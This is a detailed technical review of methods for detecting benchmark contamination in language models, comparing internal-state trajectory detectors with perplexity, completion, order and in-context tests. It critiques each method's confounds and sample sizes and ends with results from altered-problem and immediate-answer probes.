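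*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* applies the logit lens at the end of each written reasoning step, in nine models on seven benchmarks. A model counted as committed at a step if the correct answer's probability under the lens was above 0.3. At 61.9% of steps, this measure agreed with whether the answer had already appeared in the text. In 58% of the recorded mismatches, the lens reading barely changed while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps changed final-answer accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

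Some of the mismatches may come from the method. At the end of a sentence, the next token is rarely the answer, so the lens can show a low probability for an answer the model has already settled on. The variation between benchmarks is a bigger problem for contamination research. For Qwen2.5-32B, the match was 90% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 4% on a planning task. If the task affects timing this much, a difference in timing between a suspected benchmark and a clean one is weak evidence of memorisation.

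### When the rest of the reasoning stops mattering

A more direct way to find the point of commitment is to interrupt the model. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, let a model write its full chain of thought and split it into sentences. They then cut the chain after each sentence in turn, closed the reasoning block, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and let the model finish. A chain of n sentences gives n + 1 answers, the first of them with no reasoning at all. For each one they recorded p_i, the probability of the most likely next token after i sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

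i* = argmax (p_i − p_(i−1))

The confidence jump can also be measured between sentences of the written reasoning instead of between layers. The rise in confidence is usually concentrated in one sentence. In 3,119 chains of reasoning that gpt-oss-20b wrote for MATH-500 problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The experiments covered three open models and four datasets: MATH-500, AIME 2025, a set of logic puzzles and a set of graduate-level science questions. The boundary fell well before the end for every model and dataset, but its position varied widely between models. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 often reached its final answer after 13 to 23% of the tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. Sentences after the boundary often express doubt or recheck the result, but they have little effect on the answer.

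To test the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 by up to 5 in either direction. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The comparison isn't quite even. The test that changed the earlier numbers also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to correct itself from. The test that changed the later numbers left all the reasoning up to the boundary intact. The 72% figure also means that damaging the supposedly redundant text changed the answer in the other 28% of runs. The model evidently still uses that text, perhaps by copying the answer from its most recent mention.

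### Recall or an easy problem?

An early boundary could mean that the model recalled the answer without using the rest of the text, or that the problem was easy. Simple recall is unlikely in this study because Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every chain where the reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. These filters also removed the easiest problems. In the remaining chains, the model needed at least some written text to reach its answer, which fits a short derivation better than a stored result. The text could still have cued a memorised answer, for example if the first sentences restated the problem as it appeared in the training data.

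The position of the boundary also depends on how much the model writes afterwards. A model that reaches the answer after 1,000 tokens has its boundary at 50% if it writes 1,000 more, and at 20% if it writes 4,000 more. Long checking after the answer therefore makes commitment look earlier. This could explain part of the gap between Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b, which worked on the same datasets. Scalena and colleagues found that model family affected the boundary more than task difficulty did, whereas a related study by Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered. Neither result concerns memory. To test for memory, researchers would need exchangeable sets of seen and unseen problems, and should measure the boundary in tokens as well as percentages.

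The excluded chains may be more interesting for studying contamination. When a model correctly answers a long competition problem without writing out any reasoning, the answer is hard to explain by inference. A method called the Zero-CoT Probe builds on such answers.

Problems that a model is unlikely to have memorised show what to expect when it works out an answer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) generated small arithmetic puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and token position to read the value of each variable from the model's internal state. They tested the probes on equations that were not in the probes' training set.

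In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe at any point in the question read B correctly 50.5% of the time and A only 17.9%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. During the chain of thought, the figures rose to 100% for B and 97.4% for A. All nine models tested on this type of puzzle followed the same pattern, with the best probe for A reaching at most 26% before the reasoning and at least 93% during it.

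Kudo and colleagues then replaced some internal states with states from a run on a different puzzle. Replacements in the written reasoning could change the final answer to that of the other puzzle, while replacements in the question had little effect. Each step depended mainly on the latest equations that contained the information it needed. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the final value of A, the text directly before that value was "A = 1 + 5", so only one addition was left. A trajectory read at that position would reflect this easy sum, however long the earlier derivation was.

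These puzzles are far simpler than competition problems, and the prompt included three worked examples that encouraged the model to work step by step. Kudo and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Cox in which a probe at the end of the prompt could predict a model's answers to sports questions, which mostly require stored facts, but worked less well for logical deduction. An answer that a probe can read before the reasoning starts is therefore better evidence of recall than one that settles in an early layer when the model writes its final answer, as long as the problem is too long to solve in a single pass.

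### Depth averaged over the whole response

Instead of choosing one position, a detector could use every token in the response. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* does this with its share of late-settling tokens. It measures the gap between each layer's distribution and the final one with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, which is 0 when the two are identical. The token at position t settles at the first layer where D is at most 0.5:

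c_t = min { l : D_(t,l) ≤ 0.5 }

The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens for which c_t falls in roughly the last 15% of the layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model). Tokens in a fixed phrase tend to settle early, while those after an operator such as "+" or "=" tend to settle late.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* tested eight model configurations on four benchmarks, with 25 responses per question. For each of the 32 combinations, it sorted the responses into five groups by their ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.687 but ranged from −0.66 to 0.98. Each correlation was calculated from only five points, so high values can easily arise by chance. Response length had an average correlation of −0.594 with accuracy, so longer responses tended to be less accurate.

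If recalled answers are correct and settle early, contamination should weaken this correlation by adding correct answers to the groups with low ratios. The published figures fit this only partly. The average correlation is lower on AIME 2024 (0.45) than on AIME 2025 (0.70), and the only two negative correlations are on the older exam. But the highest average, 0.87, is on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark that has also been public since at least 2024. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between the two exams may well be noise.

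The ratio also seems to measure something other than how the answer forms. Its inventors used it to pick the better half of 48 responses to each AIME 2025 problem, then took a majority vote. Accuracy was 94.7% when they computed the ratio from only the first 50 tokens and 94.0% when they used the full responses. Fifty tokens are usually too few to reach the answer, so the ratio may reflect how a model begins a response. Anyone using it to detect contamination would need to show that it measures more than that.

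### Contamination during reasoning training

Training a model to reason creates new ways for test questions to leak. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied contamination at two stages. It can enter while an ordinary model learns to reason, through fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning. It can also enter when a developer fine-tunes a finished reasoning model on test questions with chains of thought as a final step. At each stage, the team leaked a random half of six benchmarks and tested whether ten existing detectors could tell it from the other half.

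At the first stage, some detectors worked until reinforcement learning began. The best of them, which compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, had an average AUROC of 0.89 on a contaminated Qwen2.5-7B model. After brief reinforcement learning on clean problems, this fell to 0.80. A simpler test based on the average probability of the response fell from 0.75 to 0.61. The model still scored about 5 percentage points higher than one with the same training and no leak. Wang and colleagues attribute the lost signal largely to clipping, a common reinforcement learning technique that limits how much a single update can change the model. Without clipping, the simpler test's AUROC was 0.73.

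At the second stage, nearly all the detectors performed close to chance, although the leak had raised average accuracy by about 3 to 12 points, depending on the model. The contaminated models had become more confident on both the leaked half and the unseen half. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the underlying methods and applied them to similar questions instead of memorising particular solutions.

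None of the ten detectors uses layer-by-layer predictions, so a trajectory detector might do better. But if training on half of a benchmark also changes how a model handles the other half, the difficulty doesn't depend on which signals the detector uses. The internal-state detector in *DICE* had the same problem with the unseen half of GSM8K.

Leaks can also happen during reinforcement learning. Pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning teach a model to make the training text more probable, and most output tests look for that raised probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and the training rewards those that end in the correct answer, so the model never has to reproduce a given solution. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that existing tests performed close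 to guessing on this kind of leak.

Their alternative, Self-Critique, rests on the idea that repeated rewards on a problem lock the model into one line of reasoning. It asks the model to solve the problem, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. For both responses it records the entropy of the prediction at every token, which gives two sequences, E₁ and E₂. The score is their cosine similarity, with the shorter sequence padded with zeros, multiplied by a penalty for unequal length:

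score = cos(E₁, E₂) × (shorter length / longer length)

A high score means that the model's uncertainty rises and falls in the same places both times, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign of contamination. Self-Critique follows the final layer's entropy through the text, whereas LogitTrace follows entropy through the layers at one position. For their main tests, Tao and colleagues added half of the problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 to a large set of training problems and withheld the other half, leaving about 15 seen and 15 unseen problems per exam.

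### Reading the question instead of the answer

*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same kind of leak in the model's internal states. It measures only how the model processes the question, so it doesn't need to choose a position in the response. A second language model first writes several questions similar to the original. LaRA then blanks out a key piece of information, such as a number, in the original and in each similar question. At each layer, it averages the internal state over all the question's tokens and records how far this average moves. The three measures below use Δ₀ for the shift in the original and Δ_i for the shift in similar question i.

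- Representation shift magnitude compares the size of the original's shift, S₀ = |Δ₀|, with the sizes for the similar questions: (S₀ − mean S_i) / standard deviation of S_i. If blanking moves the original by 12 units and the others by 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the value is 2. A high value should mean that the model depends heavily on the exact details.
- Directional collapse is the cosine of the angle between Δ₀ and the average Δ_i. It is close to 1 when the original shifts in the same direction as the similar questions.
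- The representation stability index uses paraphrases of the blanked questions. It measures how widely the paraphrases of the original scatter around their average state, again relative to the similar questions. Despite the name, a low value means more stability, which Gwak and colleagues associate with memorisation.

LaRA standardises each measure against clean problems, reverses the sign of the third, and averages the results over all layers. It needs a sample of clean problems but no trained classifier.

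The main test used LIMR, Eurus and Olmo, three open models whose reinforcement learning data are public. For each model, Gwak and colleagues compared 30 problems from its training data with the 30 AIME 2026 problems. The table gives the AUROC, with an approximate 95% interval calculated from the number of items by a standard formula. Perplexity, a simple output test, measures how unpredictable a text is to the model.

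| Detector | LIMR | Eurus | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRA | 0.80 (0.69–0.91) | 0.63 (0.49–0.77) | 0.54 (0.39–0.69) |
| Self-Critique | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.70 (0.57–0.83) | 0.42 (0.27–0.57) |
| Perplexity | 0.73 (0.60–0.86) | 0.68 (0.54–0.82) | 0.49 (0.34–0.64) |

With 30 items in each group, the AUROC of a detector that only guesses has a standard error of

√((30 + 30 + 1) / (12 × 30 × 30)) ≈ 0.075

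so it would land anywhere between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of such tests. LaRA clearly beats guessing only on LIMR. Even there, its interval overlaps widely with that of perplexity. Gwak and colleagues resampled their Eurus results and found similar uncertainty: for a Self-Critique AUROC of 0.68 after one further round of training, the interval ran from 0.52 to 0.83. Elsewhere they give the AUROC for the same detector and checkpoint as 0.58. Detection rates at a 5% false positive rate are less certain still, since 5% of 30 clean problems is one or two problems. One of their intervals for such a rate runs from 0 to 0.92.

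The two groups of problems also differ in age, the same confound as in other sets split by date, because AIME 2026 is newer than the training problems. Gwak and colleagues restricted the training problems to olympiad level to match AIME 2026's difficulty, but one of the examples they print only requires calculating the percentage by which one price exceeds another. Before reinforcement learning, Eurus's base model solved 8 of the 30 training problems within five attempts and 1 of the 30 from AIME 2026. The separation LaRA finds may therefore partly reflect difficulty, or the base model's exposure to the older problems in pre-training. Running LaRA on the base model would show how much of the separation existed before reinforcement learning.

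A second test used two sets of logic puzzles from Tao and colleagues, with trained and untrained puzzles of the same kind. In four comparisons on LIMR, LaRA's AUROC was 0.78 to 0.82 and Self-Critique's was 0.46 to 0.53. On Eurus, LaRA scored 0.62 to 0.72 and Self-Critique 0.58 to 0.66. These results are better evidence of memory than the main test, because topic and difficulty should be much the same in both groups. The match may not be exact, since Tao and colleagues took the trained puzzles from existing datasets and generated the untrained ones. A text-only classifier could show whether the two groups differ.

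Other results are harder to explain by memorisation. Gwak and colleagues trained LIMR and Eurus for two more rounds on 1,000 problems that included the 30 from the test, which should have strengthened any memory of them. LaRA's AUROC went from 0.80 to 0.72 and then 0.81 on LIMR, and from 0.63 to 0.68 and then 0.70 on Eurus. These changes are all within the noise. The results for the second measure, directional collapse, also conflict with each other. The score treats high values as a sign of contamination, yet Gwak and colleagues report that contaminated items in LIMR had much lower values than clean ones at every depth. The measure should therefore rank clean items above contaminated ones, but they report that it has an AUROC of 0.71 on LIMR when used alone.

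On LIMR, LaRA's AUROC was about 0.8 whether the score used the first, middle or last third of the layers. If memory shows up only in later layers, as Braun's test assumes, a signal that is equally strong at every depth looks more like a difference between the texts. The model could also be recognising the question's wording from memory in its earliest layers. Neither explanation requires the answer to settle early, and LaRA never measures the answer.

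## How does it compare with tests on the model's output?

LogitTrace and LaRA both need a model's internal states, so only people who have the model's weights can use them. Output tests need only the text a model writes or the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Most of them test whether the model has memorised the wording of a question, whereas LogitTrace tracks how the start of the answer forms, so the two approaches can disagree about an item without either being wrong.

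### Tests for a single item

A completion test needs only the model's text: the auditor gives the model the first part of a problem and checks whether it reproduces the rest exactly. A long exact match is hard to explain except by memory, but a model can often guess a short ending. He and colleagues' completion test flagged 11.6% of the clean items for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wu and colleagues gave the same models the first 60% of each problem, and the models completed at most 0.4% of any of these clean benchmarks, so He and colleagues probably left shorter endings to complete. He and colleagues also used completion to label the contaminated items, some of which may have had guessable endings too.

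TS-Guessing, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, also needs only text. The auditor hides part of a test item and asks the model to fill it in. In a multiple-choice question, the auditor hides a wrong option. Knowing how to solve the question doesn't reveal which wrong answer the exam writer chose, so an exact match points to memory rather than competence. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) also shuffle the options first and check whether the model gives the original position. For questions without options, the auditor hides a key word, but the rest of the text may give it away.

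Perplexity requires the probability that the model assigns to each token of a given text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)))

Here n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss. *Win-k* (2025) explains that the average loss is used because models typically have a lower loss on texts they were trained on. But they also have a low loss on plain, formulaic text they have never seen.

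The minimum-probability score, Min-K%, is meant to reduce this problem. It averages log p over only the least probable K% of the tokens, because a memorised text should contain few tokens with very low probability. Suppose a model gives nine tokens of a ten-token text a probability of 0.9 and the tenth a probability of 0.001. The perplexity is about 2.2, the same as for a second text whose ten tokens each have a probability of 0.46. With K = 10, Min-K% uses only the least probable token, so the first text scores much lower than the second, which suggests it is less likely to have been memorised.

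An auditor can measure output variety by recording the model's most probable answer, sampling several more with some randomness, and checking how much they differ from the first. A memorised answer should come out nearly the same each time. The test needs only the model's text output, but it takes many queries. A model also repeats itself on problems it finds easy, so this test, like a trajectory detector, can mistake competence for memorisation.

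### The head-to-head figures

He and colleagues compared LogitTrace with all of these tests except Min-K%. Each cell gives the detection rate and then the false positive rate.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, rephrased | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, original | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 100% / 11.6% | 16.7% / 3.7% | 100% / 8.7% | 18.3% / 3.7% |
| TS-Guessing | 92.7% / 14.5% | 21.3% / 15.0% | 96.4% / 11.4% | 19.5% / 13.9% |
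| Perplexity | 87.6% / 1.1% | 29.2% / 0.4% | 96.1% / 3.8% | 38.4% / 3.7% |
| Output variety | 64.7% / 28.0% | 62.6% / 45.3% | 71.3% / 19.3% | 50.5% / 20.9% |
| LogitTrace | 95.6% / 5.6% | 63.1% / 2.2% | 89.4% / 5.6% | 56.2% / 2.6% |

Completion detects 100% of the contaminated original items because completion was also used to label them. This labelling probably favours perplexity too, since a passage that a model reproduces by choosing its most probable token at each step is likely to have a low perplexity. The comparison doesn't measure how well any of the five tests would do on problems that the models had seen but could not complete, because the contaminated set excludes them.

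On original text, perplexity does about as well as LogitTrace for three of the four models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it catches more contaminated items and raises fewer false alarms. For Qwen2.5-7B, it catches fewer contaminated items but raises fewer false alarms. The two methods are almost level for Llama-3.1-8B, where perplexity flags 93.7% of contaminated items and 11.2% of clean ones, compared with 95.7% and 12.8% for LogitTrace. Perplexity fails only on Qwen3-8B, where it flags 70.0% of contaminated items and 39.7% of clean ones. An auditor who has the exact leaked wording therefore gains little from examining the layers of the three older models.

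LogitTrace does clearly better on rephrased text. For Qwen2.5-7B, the output variety test detects almost as many contaminated items but has far more false positives. Given 100 contaminated and 100 clean items, it would flag about 63 contaminated and 45 clean ones, while LogitTrace would flag 63 and 2.

This lead is partly a result of the experiment's design. GPT-4o-mini had only just written the new wording, so no model could have memorised it, and tests for memorised wording were bound to do badly. Perplexity may also have done badly because its cutoff was too strict. It flagged only 0.4% of the clean rephrased items for Qwen2.5-7B, so a looser cutoff might have detected more than 29.2% of the contaminated ones without flagging too many clean ones. He and colleagues report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, for LogitTrace but not for the other methods.

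LogitTrace also had the advantage of being trained on labelled items, so it could use differences between the exams that remain after rewording, whereas the other tests reduce each item to a score or a match. A fairer comparison would add a classifier trained on the same items' text, or one trained on several output scores together.

At least one of the figures for the competing tests also looks wrong. TS-Guessing detects 29.1% of rephrased items for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.3% of "perturbed" ones, although GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets from nearly identical instructions.

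### Likelihood tests on exchangeable sets

Tests that use token probabilities have done poorly since researchers began to control for differences in the text. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that these tests performed near chance on single texts from pre-training. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, attribute this to models seeing most pre-training text only about once, and to overlap between seen and unseen text, which blurs the boundary between them.

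*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a cleaner test from the order of training. Developers shuffle the text before training, so the text a model has processed by a given step should not differ systematically from the text still to come. The paper compares texts from before and after step 97,000, using Pythia models saved at that step. Classifiers that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.490 to 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected if the two sets match. Six published tests, including loss, Min-K% and its refinement Min-K%++, scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. With standard errors of about 0.013, none was reliably better than guessing.

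MIMIR, an earlier benchmark, leaves out unseen texts that overlap too much with the training data. Wang and colleagues point out that the remaining unseen texts therefore differ from the seen texts, which are not filtered. Meeus and colleagues could sometimes tell the two groups apart by word counts alone, with an AUROC of up to 0.86. Makhija and colleagues tested their internal-state detector on texts with the same kind of filter, so its score may partly reflect these differences. Running it on the before-and-after sets would show how much of the score comes from memory.

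The near-chance results apply to ordinary text that a model saw about once, and likelihood tests do better when the model has seen the text more often. But nobody has shown that LogitTrace beats perplexity on examples that differ only in how much the model was exposed to them.

### Adding up weak signals over a benchmark

A score that is nearly useless for one item can still reveal contamination across many. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how many items an auditor needs for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false alarm rate:

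m ≈ (2.49 / (α e))²

Here α is the share of items that the model has seen, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. If e is 0.2 and the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC for a single item is only about 0.56. Even so, the auditor would need only 155 items if the model had seen the whole benchmark, but about 3,900 if it had seen a fifth of it. The formula is a rough guide, because it assumes that the auditor already knows how unseen items score, and its sample sizes failed in all nine settings where Shihab and colleagues tested it on matched texts.

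That knowledge usually has to come from a reference set. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested LLM Dataset Inference, which combines several likelihood scores and checks whether the suspected set looks more familiar to the model than an unseen one. With about 2,000 documents from each of four sources in the Pile, the method was correct in 28 of 32 cases. All four errors were failures to detect web text the models had trained on. But the method produced false positives when the reference set differed from the suspected one in other ways. Across 25 models and three methods, only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

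With CoDeC, another of the methods, the auditor measures how well the model predicts an item alone and then with another item from the same dataset in front of it. The contamination score is the share of items the model predicts worse with the example. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that an example teaches a model little about a dataset whose style and vocabulary it has already learned, and may disrupt its memory of the exact text. In the comparison by Zarzecki and colleagues, CoDeC flagged every Pile source, including the parts the models had not trained on, and so was right in 16 of 32 cases. It detects familiarity with a kind of text, so it can't show whether a model has seen a particular half of a benchmark.

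The order test needs no reference set. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, start from the fact that the order of items in a benchmark file is often arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than a shuffled one. The auditor joins the items into one long text, computes its probability in the published order, and repeats this for many random orders:

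p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, p is 0.01. Oren and colleagues also give a faster version that divides the file into about 50 groups, compares the published order of each group with the average of its shuffles, and uses a t-test to check whether the published order tends to be more probable.

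Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The faster version of their test didn't detect the three sets that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For the seven that appeared 10 times or more, every p-value was below 0.0000000001. In further runs, detection began at around four copies. They then tested five existing models on eight public benchmarks and found no clear sign of widespread verbatim contamination. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, is borderline given how many tests they ran.

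A model's competence can't explain why it prefers an arbitrary order of problems, which gives this test an advantage over most others. But the test misses paraphrases, shuffled copies and problems that leaked one at a time. It also requires the order to be arbitrary, whereas the AIME arranges its problems roughly from easy to hard. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and found p-values below 0.001 on four of them for three instruction-tuned models. XQuAD, one of the four, lists several questions about the same passage together, so an uncontaminated model might also prefer the published order. This grouping can't fully explain the result, because the Gemma base model showed no sign of contamination.

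"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" (Oren and colleagues) presents a method that needs the model's token probabilities for a supplied text. Most providers of closed models no longer offer these, so the method can't be used on their models, despite the paper's title.

### Auditing a closed model through its text

Lau and colleagues adapted the idea behind CoDeC to models that return only text. They give the model a document up to a certain token and record whether it predicts the next one correctly. Then they add extracts from three similar documents and ask again. The context can turn a wrong prediction into a right one or a right one into a wrong one, and the score is the share of these changes that are harmful:

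S = harmed / (helped + harmed)

In one patent text from the training data, context helped at 2 positions and harmed at 11, so S is 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, it helped at 10 and harmed at 1, so S is 0.09. Only about a tenth of positions change. To save queries, the method tests at most 16 positions per document, chosen where the preceding words also occur in the added context. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries.

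The main test used 11 open models and compared datasets from their training data with mostly newer datasets they had not seen. Because these datasets differ in more than whether the models had seen them, Lau and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they repeatedly divided 16 collections of text at random into seen and unseen groups, and trained 14 models for one pass on the seen groups. The table gives the AUROC for whole datasets and for single documents. The zlib score adjusts the loss for how well an ordinary file compressor shrinks the text.

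| Test | Pre-trained models: datasets | Pre-trained models: documents | Random exposure: datasets | Random exposure: documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.849 | 0.808 |
| Min-K% | 0.599 | 0.580 | 0.879 | 0.835 |
| zlib | 0.759 | 0.771 | 0.550 | 0.555 |
| CoDeC | 0.961 | 0.856 | 0.951 | 0.770 |
| Lau and colleagues | 0.952 | 0.780 | 0.858 | 0.706 |

On the pre-trained models, a text-only classifier reached 0.718 for whole datasets, so differences in the text could explain most of the zlib result. In the random experiment, zlib dropped almost to chance. The loss and Min-K% tests did better there, presumably because the models had trained on little besides the seen collections, so their exposure was much more concentrated. This suggests that likelihood tests fail on pre-training text in large part because the models' exposure to it is faint.

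Lau and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that comes close to the control LogitTrace lacks. They trained copies of one Pythia model on GSM8K, on a set of programming problems, on both, or on neither. A text-only classifier could tell the two datasets apart perfectly. The score separated them with an AUROC of 0.949 or 0.960 when the model had trained on only one, but only 0.51 to 0.53 when it had trained on both or neither. The score therefore depends on which dataset the model trained on, not on how the texts differ. It may still detect familiarity with a dataset rather than memory of its items, because Lau and colleagues did not test unseen items from a dataset the model had trained on.

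The method did not produce usable results on commercial models. To continue a document, a model must treat the document's text as the start of its own reply, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered as an assistant instead and gave the expected token at about 1% of positions. Opus 4.5's maximum score of 1.00 on MATH-500 came from just three changed predictions in one document. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue the text, but they did not score clearly higher on likely training data than on material from 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scored 0.52 on MATH-500 and 0.50 on AIME 2026. Lau and colleagues think that strong models already predict familiar kinds of text so well that context changes few predictions. If so, the test will get weaker as models improve.

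### Contamination hidden by translation

Abbas and colleagues tested whether a leak in one language can raise scores in another without showing up in output tests. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on English training questions plus 0, 10, 50 or 100% of MMLU's test questions in Arabic. Then they tested the models on the English originals.

| Model | English accuracy, no Arabic test questions | English accuracy, all Arabic test questions |
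|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

Accuracy rose at every step for all four models. But adding Arabic questions also increased the total amount of training, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. This is a particular concern for Gemma, which started below the 25% that guessing would give.

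The output tests found little. In TS-Guessing with shuffled options, a model would give the hidden option's original position 25% of the time by chance. Llama did so 64.5% of the time with half of the Arabic questions, but Qwen never exceeded 25.6% and Mistral stayed below 3%. Min-K%++ had an AUROC of 0.33 to 0.44 on MMLU. Values so far below 0.5 mean that the test ranked the exposed questions as less familiar than the others, though Abbas and colleagues treat them as no signal. The two groups of questions may have differed in wording from the start, and without a run on models that had seen no Arabic questions, we can't tell whether exposure changed the score.

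An alternative test measures how often a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. For Gemma, this rate rose from 27% to 85% with full exposure. Yet Gemma answered only 28% of the English questions correctly, so most of the matching answers were probably wrong. A model that chose the same letter for nearly every question would produce the same result.

LogitTrace has not been tested on this kind of leak. On the French problems that He and colleagues used, it detected more contaminated items than perplexity did for three of the four models. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, perplexity detected slightly more (84.4% against 78.1%) but also flagged 64.8% of the clean items. An auditor who suspects a translated leak has the reverse case, in which the test question is the original and the leaked copy is the translation.

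### Choosing a test

Trajectory detectors cannot be used on a closed model, and perplexity and the order test can be used only if the provider returns token probabilities. The best first test is completion. If the model reproduces a long and distinctive passage, or the exact text of a wrong option, memorisation is by far the most likely explanation. Failure to do so is only weak evidence against memorisation, since a model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question. Output variety is harder to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that tests without access to probabilities must distinguish exposure from ordinary task difficulty and from sensitivity to the prompt.

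For an open model, perplexity on the original wording is a sensible first check. It takes little compute, needs no training and did about as well as LogitTrace on most of the models in the direct comparison. It is less useful after reinforcement learning, or if the leaked copy had different wording. A trajectory detector may help in those cases, although nobody has tested LogitTrace after reinforcement learning. LogitTrace also requires numerical answers and a set of labelled items for each model, and the labels are often the hardest part to obtain.

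No test is dependable for a single item. At a 5% false positive rate on pre-trained models, CoDeC detected 35.0% of seen documents and the method of Lau and colleagues detected 17.3%. LogitTrace's rates are far higher, but they come from exams that differ in more than whether the model had seen them. For one disputed question, a long completion that matches the original text exactly is still better evidence than any of these scores.

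An auditor who has a whole benchmark has more options. If its creators shuffled the items before publishing them, the order test controls false positives most reliably. If they withheld a random part, the auditor can use dataset inference to compare it directly with the published part. Both tests detect exposure to the benchmark, but they don't measure how much of the model's score depends on recall. To measure that, the auditor can change the numbers in a problem so that the memorised answer is wrong.

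## What do altered versions of the problems reveal?

Rewording a problem leaves its correct answer unchanged, so a model or detector that does worse on the reworded version relied on the exact text. Changing the numbers or the logic changes the answer, so a model that recalls the old answer gets the new problem wrong. Researchers call both kinds of change "perturbation", which makes results easy to misread. LogitTrace's "perturbed" problems, for example, are only reworded.

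He and colleagues report that a model correctly answered that a regular pentagon must turn 72 degrees before it coincides with itself. It also answered 72 when they gave it only the keywords "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry". They take this as a sign of direct recall, but the keywords contain everything needed to solve the problem. When they changed the pentagon to a hexagon, the model answered 60, and for an impossible polygon with 4.5 sides it answered 80. Each answer is 360 divided by the number of sides, so the model could apply a rule even if it had also memorised the pentagon answer.

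Rewording alone has little effect on strong models. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), GPT-5 lost less than 1% on reworded problems, two Claude models lost 3.27% each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than on the originals. These results can't rule out recall, because a model that has linked an answer to a question's meaning rather than its exact words would also do well.

### Forcing an immediate answer

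A model that writes out its reasoning can often solve a problem whether or not it has seen it before, which hides how much memory contributed. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes the chain of thought (CoT). Its Zero-CoT Probe begins an open model's reply with "The final answer is:" and an open answer box, so the model has to fill in the answer immediately. It instructs closed models to give only the answer.

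A correct immediate answer could still come from fast calculation, so the team compares the original problems with a reference set that has new numbers of similar size, new wording and a new setting, but the same solution steps. One original problem asks for the average number of pages in six books that form a stack 12 inches thick, at 80 pages to the inch, which gives 160. The reference version has five notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch, which gives 270. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the reference problems, and two other models had to agree that each answer was right. A model should do equally well on both sets if it calculates the answers, but better on the originals if it recalls them.

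The table gives the share of correct immediate answers. The MATH and GSM8K problems come from those datasets' training splits, which the developers of both models confirm they used. GSM1k is a newly written set of problems designed to match GSM8K, and neither model should have seen it.

| Model and problems | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Reworded, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 53.1% | 47.1% | 35.3% |
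| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 45.8% | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 37.1% | 30.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 29.8% | 27.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM1k | 23.5% | – | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM1k | 16.0% | – | 21.5% |

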